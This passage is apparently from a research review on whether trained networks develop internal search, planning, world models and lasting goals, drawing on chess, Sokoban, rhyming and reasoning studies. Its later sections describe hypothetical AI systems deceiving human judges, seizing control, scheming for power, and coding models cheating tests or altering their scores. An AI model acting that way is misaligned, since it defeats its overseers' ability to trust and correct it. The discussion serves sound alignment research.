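- They changed a detail of the board and copied the activations for one square from the changed run into the original one. Doing this in layer 10 for the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) would typically cut the probability of a correct move from 50 to 13 per cent. Nearly all other squares mattered much less.
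- One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Cutting this single connection sharply reduced the odds of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. It had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections all at once.
- A probe could predict the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a copy of the network with random weights.

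These results show that the network uses information about a later move to choose its first move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, a process they say one might call search. They also chose positions in which look-ahead was likely.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a network compares alternative lines of play, using 609 positions with two about equally good moves. Disrupting the activations for one line's follow-up move often made the network more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if it compares where the lines lead. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, although the seventh was faint.

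The important attention head responded to the same patterns of squares whether they occurred early or late in a line. This suggests a reusable mechanism rather than a separate rule for each tactic, but Cruz acknowledges it could still be sophisticated pattern matching.

Even when the look-ahead works, it may not determine the network's final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was different. In these puzzles too, the network showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found.

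In one set of puzzles, the right move was usually a sacrifice, but the network tended to play a quieter move. Its later layers seem to favour safe moves, which is presumably sensible in most games. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

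On these puzzles, the tree search that produces the network's training targets put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the right move on average, so the training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. The look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the network's output, and heuristics can outweigh it, so finding a search inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

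### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from ten million human games, then trained transformers to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

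The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized the answers. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, whose ratings are on a different scale:

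| Program | Tree search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

This is amortized optimization on a large scale. Stockfish's searches for the training data would have taken about 8,864 days if run one after another. The network imitates Stockfish imperfectly. Stockfish with the same settings is 412 rating points stronger, so by the usual rating formula the network would score about 9 per cent against it.

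But "without search" refers only to the program around the network. The ratings show that strong play doesn't require a hand-written tree search, but they don't show whether the network looks ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues point out that this network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too. Testing this would require the same kind of interventions on it.

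Leela's training shows that a network can amortize search and still look ahead internally. Its network learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version of the engine, much as the other network learned from Stockfish. Both were trained to give a search's answers without running that search, yet Leela's network still developed a form of look-ahead.

This supports the claim that predicting an optimizer can produce some optimization in the predictor, although the optimizer here was a program, not a person. It also gives some support to the suspicion from the 2019 forum discussion that AlphaZero's network did some searching internally. But the look-ahead found so far is much more limited than a tree search, and adding 400 simulations still raises Leela's rating by 566 points.

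### Agents that forage

The evidence is weaker in messier environments. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only a 9-by-11 window of it, and had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in a layout that changed each episode.

The agents explored in widening loops and later returned to food by direct routes. They preferred places they had visited recently and where they had met few predators. The researchers used an agent's activations to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead with better-than-chance accuracy.

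This looks like planning over a long period, but the agents had received extra training to report their own position. Agents without that training did worse in large worlds, and the researchers could not predict their positions better than chance. An agent's present location and habits might also be enough to predict roughly where it will be later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the behaviour "planning-like", which seems right, since they did not change a plan and see the agent follow the new one.

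### What the cases have in common

The strongest evidence comes from games on a small grid with fixed rules, where looking ahead clearly helps. The networks' designs also suit the task, since both the DRC and Leela keep separate activations for each square, which gives them a natural place to store a move. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. These cases show that training can produce an internal search, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so elsewhere.

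The Sokoban agent and Leela show that a network can learn to search without modelling people. The Sokoban agent learned only from rewards, with no person or planner to imitate, and Leela's training games came from engines playing themselves. Karvonen's networks did learn chess from human games, but it is not known whether they search.

The evidence on variety is less direct. All these agents trained on large numbers of levels or positions, which fits the argument from variety, but none of the studies trained the same agent on only a few levels to check whether it still planned. It is therefore unclear whether the Sokoban agent needed most of its 900,000 levels to learn to search, or only a few hundred.

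Researchers have paid somewhat more attention to depth and capacity. Supplementary results from Bush and colleagues suggest that planning can persist despite large changes in how a network computes. Ruoss and colleagues found that a transformer with 9 million weights had a tournament rating of 2025, while one with 270 million had a rating of 2299. The larger network might search further ahead or just have better heuristics, and the ratings don't show which.

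Sokoban would be a good game for separating these influences, because a program can generate as many levels as researchers want and the tests for planning already exist. Researchers could train DRC agents of several depths on 100, 10,000 or 900,000 levels, then try to rewrite each agent's plans. They could also train some of the agents to predict human players' moves instead of rewarding them for solving levels.

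## Planning inside language models and its growth with size

Researchers have looked for planning in language models by studying rhyming poetry, where a line has to end on a particular sound and still make sense. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with that word. They had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

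### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced this line, they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the sub-networks in the model's layers. The transcoder has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them respond to a single recognizable concept, such as rabbits. At the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

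The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token at a time, and only the change at the line break altered the last word of the second line. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, the model had written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

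The planned word also influences the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a different construction that could end in "habit".

This is good evidence of a plan, but weaker evidence of a search. The model had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once, but any next-token predictor gives some probability to several words, and nothing here shows that the model compared the lines they would lead to. Nobody saw it drop a rhyme because the line wasn't working out, as the Sokoban agent drops a blocked route. When researchers changed the planned word to "green" after a line ending in "light", the model usually used it even though the two don't rhyme. If the model later checks whether its planned word rhymes, that check was too weak to override the change.

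Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later repeated the test on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. Anthropic researchers trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change worked only about half the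 time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied how this ability depends on a model's size. They call planning latent if the model doesn't write its plan down, and they set two conditions for it:

1. **Forward planning.** An internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later.
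2. **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit.

The backward condition excludes cases where a model only represents a later word early. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from naming Austin. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called, so the model isn't choosing that word to prepare for "Austin".

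In Hanna and Ameisen's main test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". If it is going to write "accountant", it has to write "an" first. They tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 14 billion (14B) weights. All five usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest models never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and only the 14B model was reliable, with over 80 per cent correct.

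The smaller models also failed on a test where they could work out the answer. Five dogs are present and four leave, so the model should write that there "is 1" left. Models below 14B could do the subtraction but didn't use the result early enough to choose the verb, so they produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article preceding that word. Deleting such features made models less likely to write "an" where they had done so correctly. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying the features by five made it much more likely to do so, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither deleting nor multiplying the features had much effect on "a", the more common article and presumably the default.

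The "accountant" planning features raise the probability of "an" partly through other features, including ones for "say a or an". When the researchers strengthened the planning features but froze the model's other features, the effect became much weaker. The 4B and 8B models had the same kind of mechanism, but far fewer planning features were active when these models failed.

This meets both conditions, with the model planning one word ahead. It doesn't show that the model searches, because the model could arrive at a single suitable profession and match the article to it without comparing "accountant" with "bookkeeper".

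Couplets require longer plans, and the Qwen models mostly improvised them. The larger models began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that represent "near the end of a line" directed attention back to the first line, and the model retrieved the rhyme sound from there. Without interference, the 14B model rhymes correctly about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme, the largest models used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which satisfies the forward condition.

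To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the one the model wrote when steered towards the new rhyme. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards that rhyme. If the model had built the new line around the rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing that line. But it was about equally likely to produce the rhyme from either line.

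The largest models showed hints of shorter plans. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model had a feature for a specific word shortly before it wrote that word, such as one for "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for articles and for rhymes, depending on how much each reduces the loss. This is some evidence against the general-purpose search Wentworth described, at least in models of this size.

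### Storing a rhyme and using it

Two other studies reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as a billion weights. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found only one model that relied on a plan stored at the line break, and it had 27 billion weights.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1B to 32B. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the activations $h$ at the end of 85 first lines with one rhyme, did the same for the other, and calculated a steering vector, for example

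$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}}\big).$$

Adding $v$ at a single token made most models rhyme with "pain" about as often as they normally rhyme at all. The researchers also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. In a separate test with questions, steering towards a different noun shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

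Ma and Rui studied 14 models from 0.6B to 70B. They trained some probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break, and others to predict it from the first word of the second line. The difference in accuracy indicates how much information about the rhyme is specifically at the line break. In Gemma-3 models, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, models up to 8B had no clear gap, but the largest model in each family had one.

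They then copied the activations at one token from a first line ending in "fear" into a run on the same line ending in "fright", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". When they copied every layer, the largest models switched to the other rhyme this often:

| Model | Layers | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 85% | 67% |
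| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 75% | 2% |

In the 11 smaller models, copying activations at the line break never changed the rhyme more than 7 per cent of the time. Most models therefore contained information at the line break that they didn't use. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer of the rhyme from the last word to the line break to five attention heads. These heads recovered about 90 per cent of the effect of copying all the activations at the best single layer. The interventions used only five pairs of prompts, but steering vectors gave the same result on a larger set.

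The two studies report many of the same results. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two model types, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test the latter. But the studies disagree about why the rhyme changes when the last word of the first line is changed from "sick" to "pain". Maar and colleagues regard this as changing a plan. An improvising model would react the same way, however, because it would look back for the sound to match and find "pain".

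The fill-in test by Maar and colleagues is better evidence of planning, because the model can't look back at a line that has been removed. But part of the result might come from a shared topic, since a poem about the night is likely to mention light whether or not the model is planning a rhyme. In the tests on articles, Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in the right direction, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for reliable success, so a weak influence could exist at 1B and become reliable only at 14B.

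*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) supports Ma and Rui for small models. Jacopin tested four models of up to 2.6B parameters and tried to insert a rhyme at the line break. In one set from Gemma 2 2B, the inserted word became the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the inserted word but keeps the original rhyme. Jacopin also took all the line-break activations from a poem with a different rhyme and copied them in. The new rhyme then appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying.

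Jacopin found that even random vectors had the most effect at the last token before the word they were meant to change. So an intervention may work best at a certain token only because it has the most direct influence there. That doesn't explain the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the intervention worked at a token several words before the rhyme. Jacopin treats the small models' failure as a limit on where the earlier finding applies, not as a refutation.

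### Larger models are not just deeper

Larger models have more layers, wider layers and more training data, so the growth of planning with size doesn't show that the extra layers are responsible. A wider model has more room for features such as "accountant", and more training could teach it to use them.

The comparison across model families counts against depth alone as the explanation. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and more than twice as many weights as Gemma-3-27B, but only the Gemma model used the rhyme at the line break. Gemma 2 9B, much smaller than either, apparently does so too. How Google designs or trains these models may matter more than their size. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their number of layers, which none of these studies did.

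Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning late because they have to both represent the later word and learn how to prepare for it in each kind of context, and there are easier ways to reduce the loss first. Pre-training may also put less pressure on models to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even if the model wrongly predicted "a". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own "a". Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect models that train on their own output to face more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues did find stronger planning in instruction-tuned versions of models, but they didn't test whether this pressure was the reason.

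### Search in written reasoning

Reinforcement learning has had a more visible effect on how models reason in writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, rewarding it for correct answers and the required format. During training, its responses became longer and it reconsidered what it had written more often. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that checking and reflection seemed to emerge by themselves. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders.

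Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers with a sum of 18 and a product of 77. It might write that 8 and 10 give 80, which is too high, then that 6 and 12 give 72, which is too low, and then that 7 and 11 give 77. Taken at face value, this text meets the definition of search, because the model generates candidates, evaluates each one and chooses by the result.

On harder problems, a model may follow an approach for many steps before giving up on it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares this backtracking to depth-first search, in which a program follows one option as far as it can, then returns to the last decision point and tries another. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) measures such behaviour by using a language model to read the reasoning and count how often it leaves a path to return to an earlier step and how often it checks a result against the target.

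Some of this behaviour was present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained model behind R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems. The model's responses included "wait", "aha" and proposals to verify its work. Reinforcement learning made such passages more frequent, but responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

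This fits the argument that a model can reuse what it learns from predicting people. The pre-trained model presumably learned to reconsider from text in which people do so, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit. But some of the passages in which the model reconsiders may have only imitated how people write when they are stuck, and had little effect on the answer.

### When the text reflects the computation

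Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether models have already settled on an answer while they still appear to be working it out. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions, and used three methods to predict the final answer from an unfinished piece of reasoning:

- A probe read the model's activations.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
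- Another language model read the text and judged whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the model reading the text could identify the answer only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning continued. The contrast was very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS.

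Bush and colleagues' test for planning in Sokoban requires a plan to influence what the agent does. Much of the reasoning on easy questions seems to fail this test, since the answer was already available and the later text rarely changed it. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence, which saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the easier set with similar accuracy. It saved only up to 30 per cent on the harder set, so more of the reasoning text there was needed to reach the answer.

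Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the model's expected answer, which suggests that these behaviors usually reflect real uncertainty. It was less clear whether the shift happened at the same point as the backtracking, so "wait" may not mark the moment when the expected answer changed.

Even when written steps are necessary, they may not describe how the model computed each step. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out the last digit. When they asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also describes models that work toward an answer both through written steps and directly from the question. The two routes merge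 in later layers.

### The network and its text

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, treat written reasoning as a form of memory. Only the text has to carry over from one step to the next, because the network can recompute its earlier activations from it. They compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add just one word each time. The person would write whatever helped them continue, and their notes might be incomplete or in a private code. For instance, they could add 10 to every intermediate result and subtract it again when reading, which would work for them but mislead anyone else.

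So a single forward pass usually doesn't contain the whole search. Without the text, the network would lose track of which approaches it had tried, and there are formal limits on how many consecutive steps it can fit into one pass. But the text can't search either. The network's weights determine which approaches it proposes, how it judges them and when it gives up. (The next section covers evidence that networks also represent how likely they are to succeed.)

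It therefore seems best to attribute the search to the network running with its text, just as a person who does long multiplication on paper is still the one multiplying. The Sokoban agent also needs memory that lasts between steps, and differs mainly in keeping it in activations. Training produced the search through text, and no programmer wrote its criterion. This is the feature that made internal optimizers a concern, and the tree search around Leela's network lacks it. A strict reader of the 2019 definition might still deny that a search through written text is internal.

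The distinction still matters in practice because developers can read, edit or stop a written search, but lose much of this control if the search moves into activations. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) looked for search in the activations of a looped 3.5B model. Its developers had trained it with varying numbers of loops, so Cui and Ye could read off the answer it would give after each loop.

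They gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions. It typically began by giving all four options similar probabilities, then favoured one. In 32 per cent of cases, it later switched to another. When asked what starfish are, for example, it first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". In 72 per cent of switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model's predictions also took 54 per cent more steps to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. If none of the options was correct, it remained uncertain throughout.

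Cui and Ye call this a search, and it does resemble trying an answer and rejecting it. But the questions supplied the candidates, so the model didn't have to generate any. A calculation that starts with rough associations and gradually becomes more accurate would also move from "fish" to "echinoderm", without testing and rejecting "fish". Cui and Ye observed the predictions change but did not alter the intermediate states to find out what caused the switch.

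## Whether success across many tasks requires a world model, a search or a goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide range of long tasks, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an accurate model of its environment. The theorem answers part of the question of what every capable agent must contain, which experiments on individual networks can't settle.

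### Recovering a model from choices

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it ends up in state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other through some series of actions.

The agent receives a goal as part of its input. The simplest goals are states to reach, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are ordered sequences of these simple goals, and the number in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to pick the alternative more likely to work.

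The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, it must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi \Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi),$$

where the maximum is over all possible policies $\pi$. This is called a regret bound. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the best possible policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The condition concerns only success rates, so it applies to agents of any design.

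Suppose that a robot can press a lift button that works 70 per cent of the time, and an outsider wants to work out this figure from the robot's choices. The outsider gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left first, then press the button ten times, with at most $k$ successes.
- Turn right first, then press the button ten times, with more than $k$ successes.

The robot can't influence the button, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative with its first move. A perfect agent turns right if $k = 6$, because the second alternative has a 65 per cent chance, and left if $k = 7$, because the first has a 62 per cent chance. The switch at 7 out of 10 suggests a probability of about 0.7. Any probability from roughly 0.65 to 0.74 would lead to the same choices, but with 100 presses the range shrinks to about one percentage point.

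By asking about every state and action in this way, the outsider can recover the whole table of probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.053 if it can handle depth 201. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.9$) must encode the probability to within 0.032 if it can handle goals of depth 5,001. For rare events, the bound is looser relative to the true probability. If something happens 1 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 51 could be wrong by up to 2.1 percentage points, about twice the true figure.

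The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals it must achieve with its first action, nobody can infer any useful limits on the probabilities from its choices. Such an agent may need to know that pressing the button is better than waiting, but pressing is better whether the button works 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent.

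They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error was still lower for agents that could handle deeper goals on average, and it fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires $\delta$ to be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the outsider's two alternatives would always reach at least half of the best possible success rate, and the outsider could learn nothing about the button from its choices.

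Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent acts deterministically. The outsider can ask the robot to choose between one failed press and a run of successful ones. One failure has a 30 per cent chance, three successes in a row have 34 per cent, and four have 24 per cent. A perfect robot will therefore choose three successes over one failure, but one failure over four successes. From these two choices, the outsider can infer that the button's probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

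The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually press the button ten times, and only its first decision requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that an agent would not need to know the environment if the goals referred to what it observes, and that the result might fail if slow agents lost points. This version therefore shows that the agent must know the odds, but it is little evidence about whether the agent can navigate.

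### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. A gigantic table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. The outsider could extract the button's probability from the table, but an agent that only looked up its actions there would never predict what the button does. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) similarly notes that an agent can learn a policy without explicitly modelling the world, although effective decisions often require implicit knowledge of how the environment behaves.

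No real network could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth. A network of limited size would have to compute its choices from something more compact, and a stored model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This compression argument seems stronger for world models than for search, because the network could use a formula to get from the model to an action, as Demski's missile does.

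Still, the theorem gives some indirect support to the argument that varied tasks favour search. A search has to predict what its candidates would lead to. If success at many long tasks already requires the knowledge to make such predictions, training may have less left to build before a search becomes useful. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, training would then have to do less to produce each bit of search. This reduction depends on whether the network stores its knowledge in a form that a search could use, which the theorem does not establish.

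The theorem also weakens one reason for thinking that modelling people is important. Some theories of human evolution attribute abilities such as planning to the demands of social life. Richens and colleagues, whose environment contains no other agents, suggest that simple either-or navigation tasks might be enough to produce such abilities if failure could be fatal and an animal had to get them right the first time.

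The theorem implies nothing about which goals an agent will have, because it takes goals as given. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two better-known problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Their own method recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. An agent that met their standard perfectly would pursue whatever goal it received, and would need no preference of its own among them.

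### From many tasks to a lasting goal

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that capable networks will nevertheless acquire lasting goals. By their definition, a network plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects actions by predicting whether they will lead to favoured outcomes. They are most concerned with *broadly scoped* goals, which apply over long periods, across many tasks or in situations unlike any in training.

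Ngo and colleagues argue that planning is useful because it makes good use of limited data, and that it helps most when actions have distant consequences. They conclude that developers will want networks that can plan, and that training will push these networks to represent goals. They leave open how far existing networks represent goals and claim only that this will become much more common.

They then argue that the goals will be broad, because networks that generalize well do so by using abstract concepts, and their goals will probably be made of the same concepts. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". And developers may train networks directly on long, open-ended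 work such as scientific research.

More varied training should remove many wrong goals. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so it always made sense to collect every key. When researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys it could no longer use. Training with both proportions would presumably have corrected this. But Ngo and colleagues expect some misleading patterns to survive any amount of variety. Many real tasks require money, computing power or other resources, so training on all of them could keep reinforcing a goal of acquiring resources.

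This is a plausible account of which goals would survive if a network has lasting goals, but a less convincing argument that it will have them. InstructGPT's behavior in French could equally come from a broad skill at following instructions. The simplicity argument also depends on how much complexity a restriction adds. A model that can use both languages already has the concept of English, so restricting a goal to English may add little.

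Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, tells a more detailed story about an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of difficult tasks, using human feedback. The story has four main steps:

1. The training makes Alex a creative planner with a broad understanding of the world.
2. Alex comes to understand how its developers train it and how they judge its work.
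3. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so Alex can earn more reward by sometimes deceiving them than by always being honest. Training reinforces this.
4. Once many copies of Alex are at work in the world and people can no longer follow what they do, seizing control becomes the best way to achieve most goals that Alex might have.

Cotra assumes the first step instead of arguing for it. The story also assumes that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions. Cotra makes these two assumptions to clarify the problem, not because they are necessarily true. The conclusion holds whether Alex's aim is reward or something else that reward happened to reinforce, but it requires an aim that lasts from one task to the next. An agent like the one in the theorem by Richens and colleagues would have no such aim.

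The third step suggests where a lasting aim could come from. If every task has a different goal, training on varied tasks may remove every narrower aim and leave only one that helps on all of them. That aim could be to pursue reward or approval, but it could also be to do what the current task requires. These two aims would lead to different behavior only where the judges make mistakes.

### Many drives instead of one goal

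Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose a different picture, called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre CHAI, describes human values as many separate influences on decisions, each active only in certain contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. If this happens often enough, it produces an influence that favours spending time with friends. Udell and Noosphere89 extend the idea to artificial networks, defining a *shard* as a computation that steers behaviour in certain contexts and that training makes more likely to become active again in similar ones.

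On this view, the agent that learned to go to red doors might have separate shards for heading to doors, heading to red things and following walls. Its behaviour in a new maze would depend on which shards the maze activated and how strongly, so no single shard would be its real objective. A 2023 episode of AXRP contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

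Shard theory fits people's changing ambitions better than the idea of a single objective does. It also fits the evidence from chess, where a preference for safe moves can override a network's look-ahead. But the theory is hard to test, because almost any behaviour is compatible with some collection of shards. Without a way to identify a shard in a network's weights, it makes few predictions that a theory of ordinary heuristics would not.

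Varied training might add a new shard for each kind of task, or, as in the regression experiments, it might favour one general computation that takes the information it needs about each task, including the goal, from the input.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers the possibility that a model's goals are mixed in with its abilities, in "a tangled kludge of local heuristics, patterns of attention, impulses". Any training that improved the abilities would then keep changing the goals too. Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25 per cent that a model somewhat better than people would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power, if it is already coherently goal-directed and understands its situation. The figure is often quoted without these conditions.

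### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. It calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would take the reward and skip the pizza. Turner doesn't expect the usual training methods to produce such agents. Reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and those computations need not be about reward. A network rewarded for finding pizza may simply be good at finding pizza.

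Turner limits the claim to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a network's weights directly towards actions that earned reward. Even these methods could produce a network that learns from the rewards in its input, as DeepMind's AdA does. When those rewards are the best guide to the task, following them helps the network do it, and the network might keep following them when they no longer match the task.

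Cheating alone doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal. A coding model that passes its tests by writing the expected answers into the program may have learned to make the tests pass, which training rewarded, without representing the reward signal at all. A more revealing experiment would give the model a way to change its recorded score without passing the tests, in an environment unlike those where it learned to cheat. If it reliably changed its score across many such environments, that would be evidence of a lasting goal. If it cheated only on programming tests, a local habit would be enough to explain the behavior.

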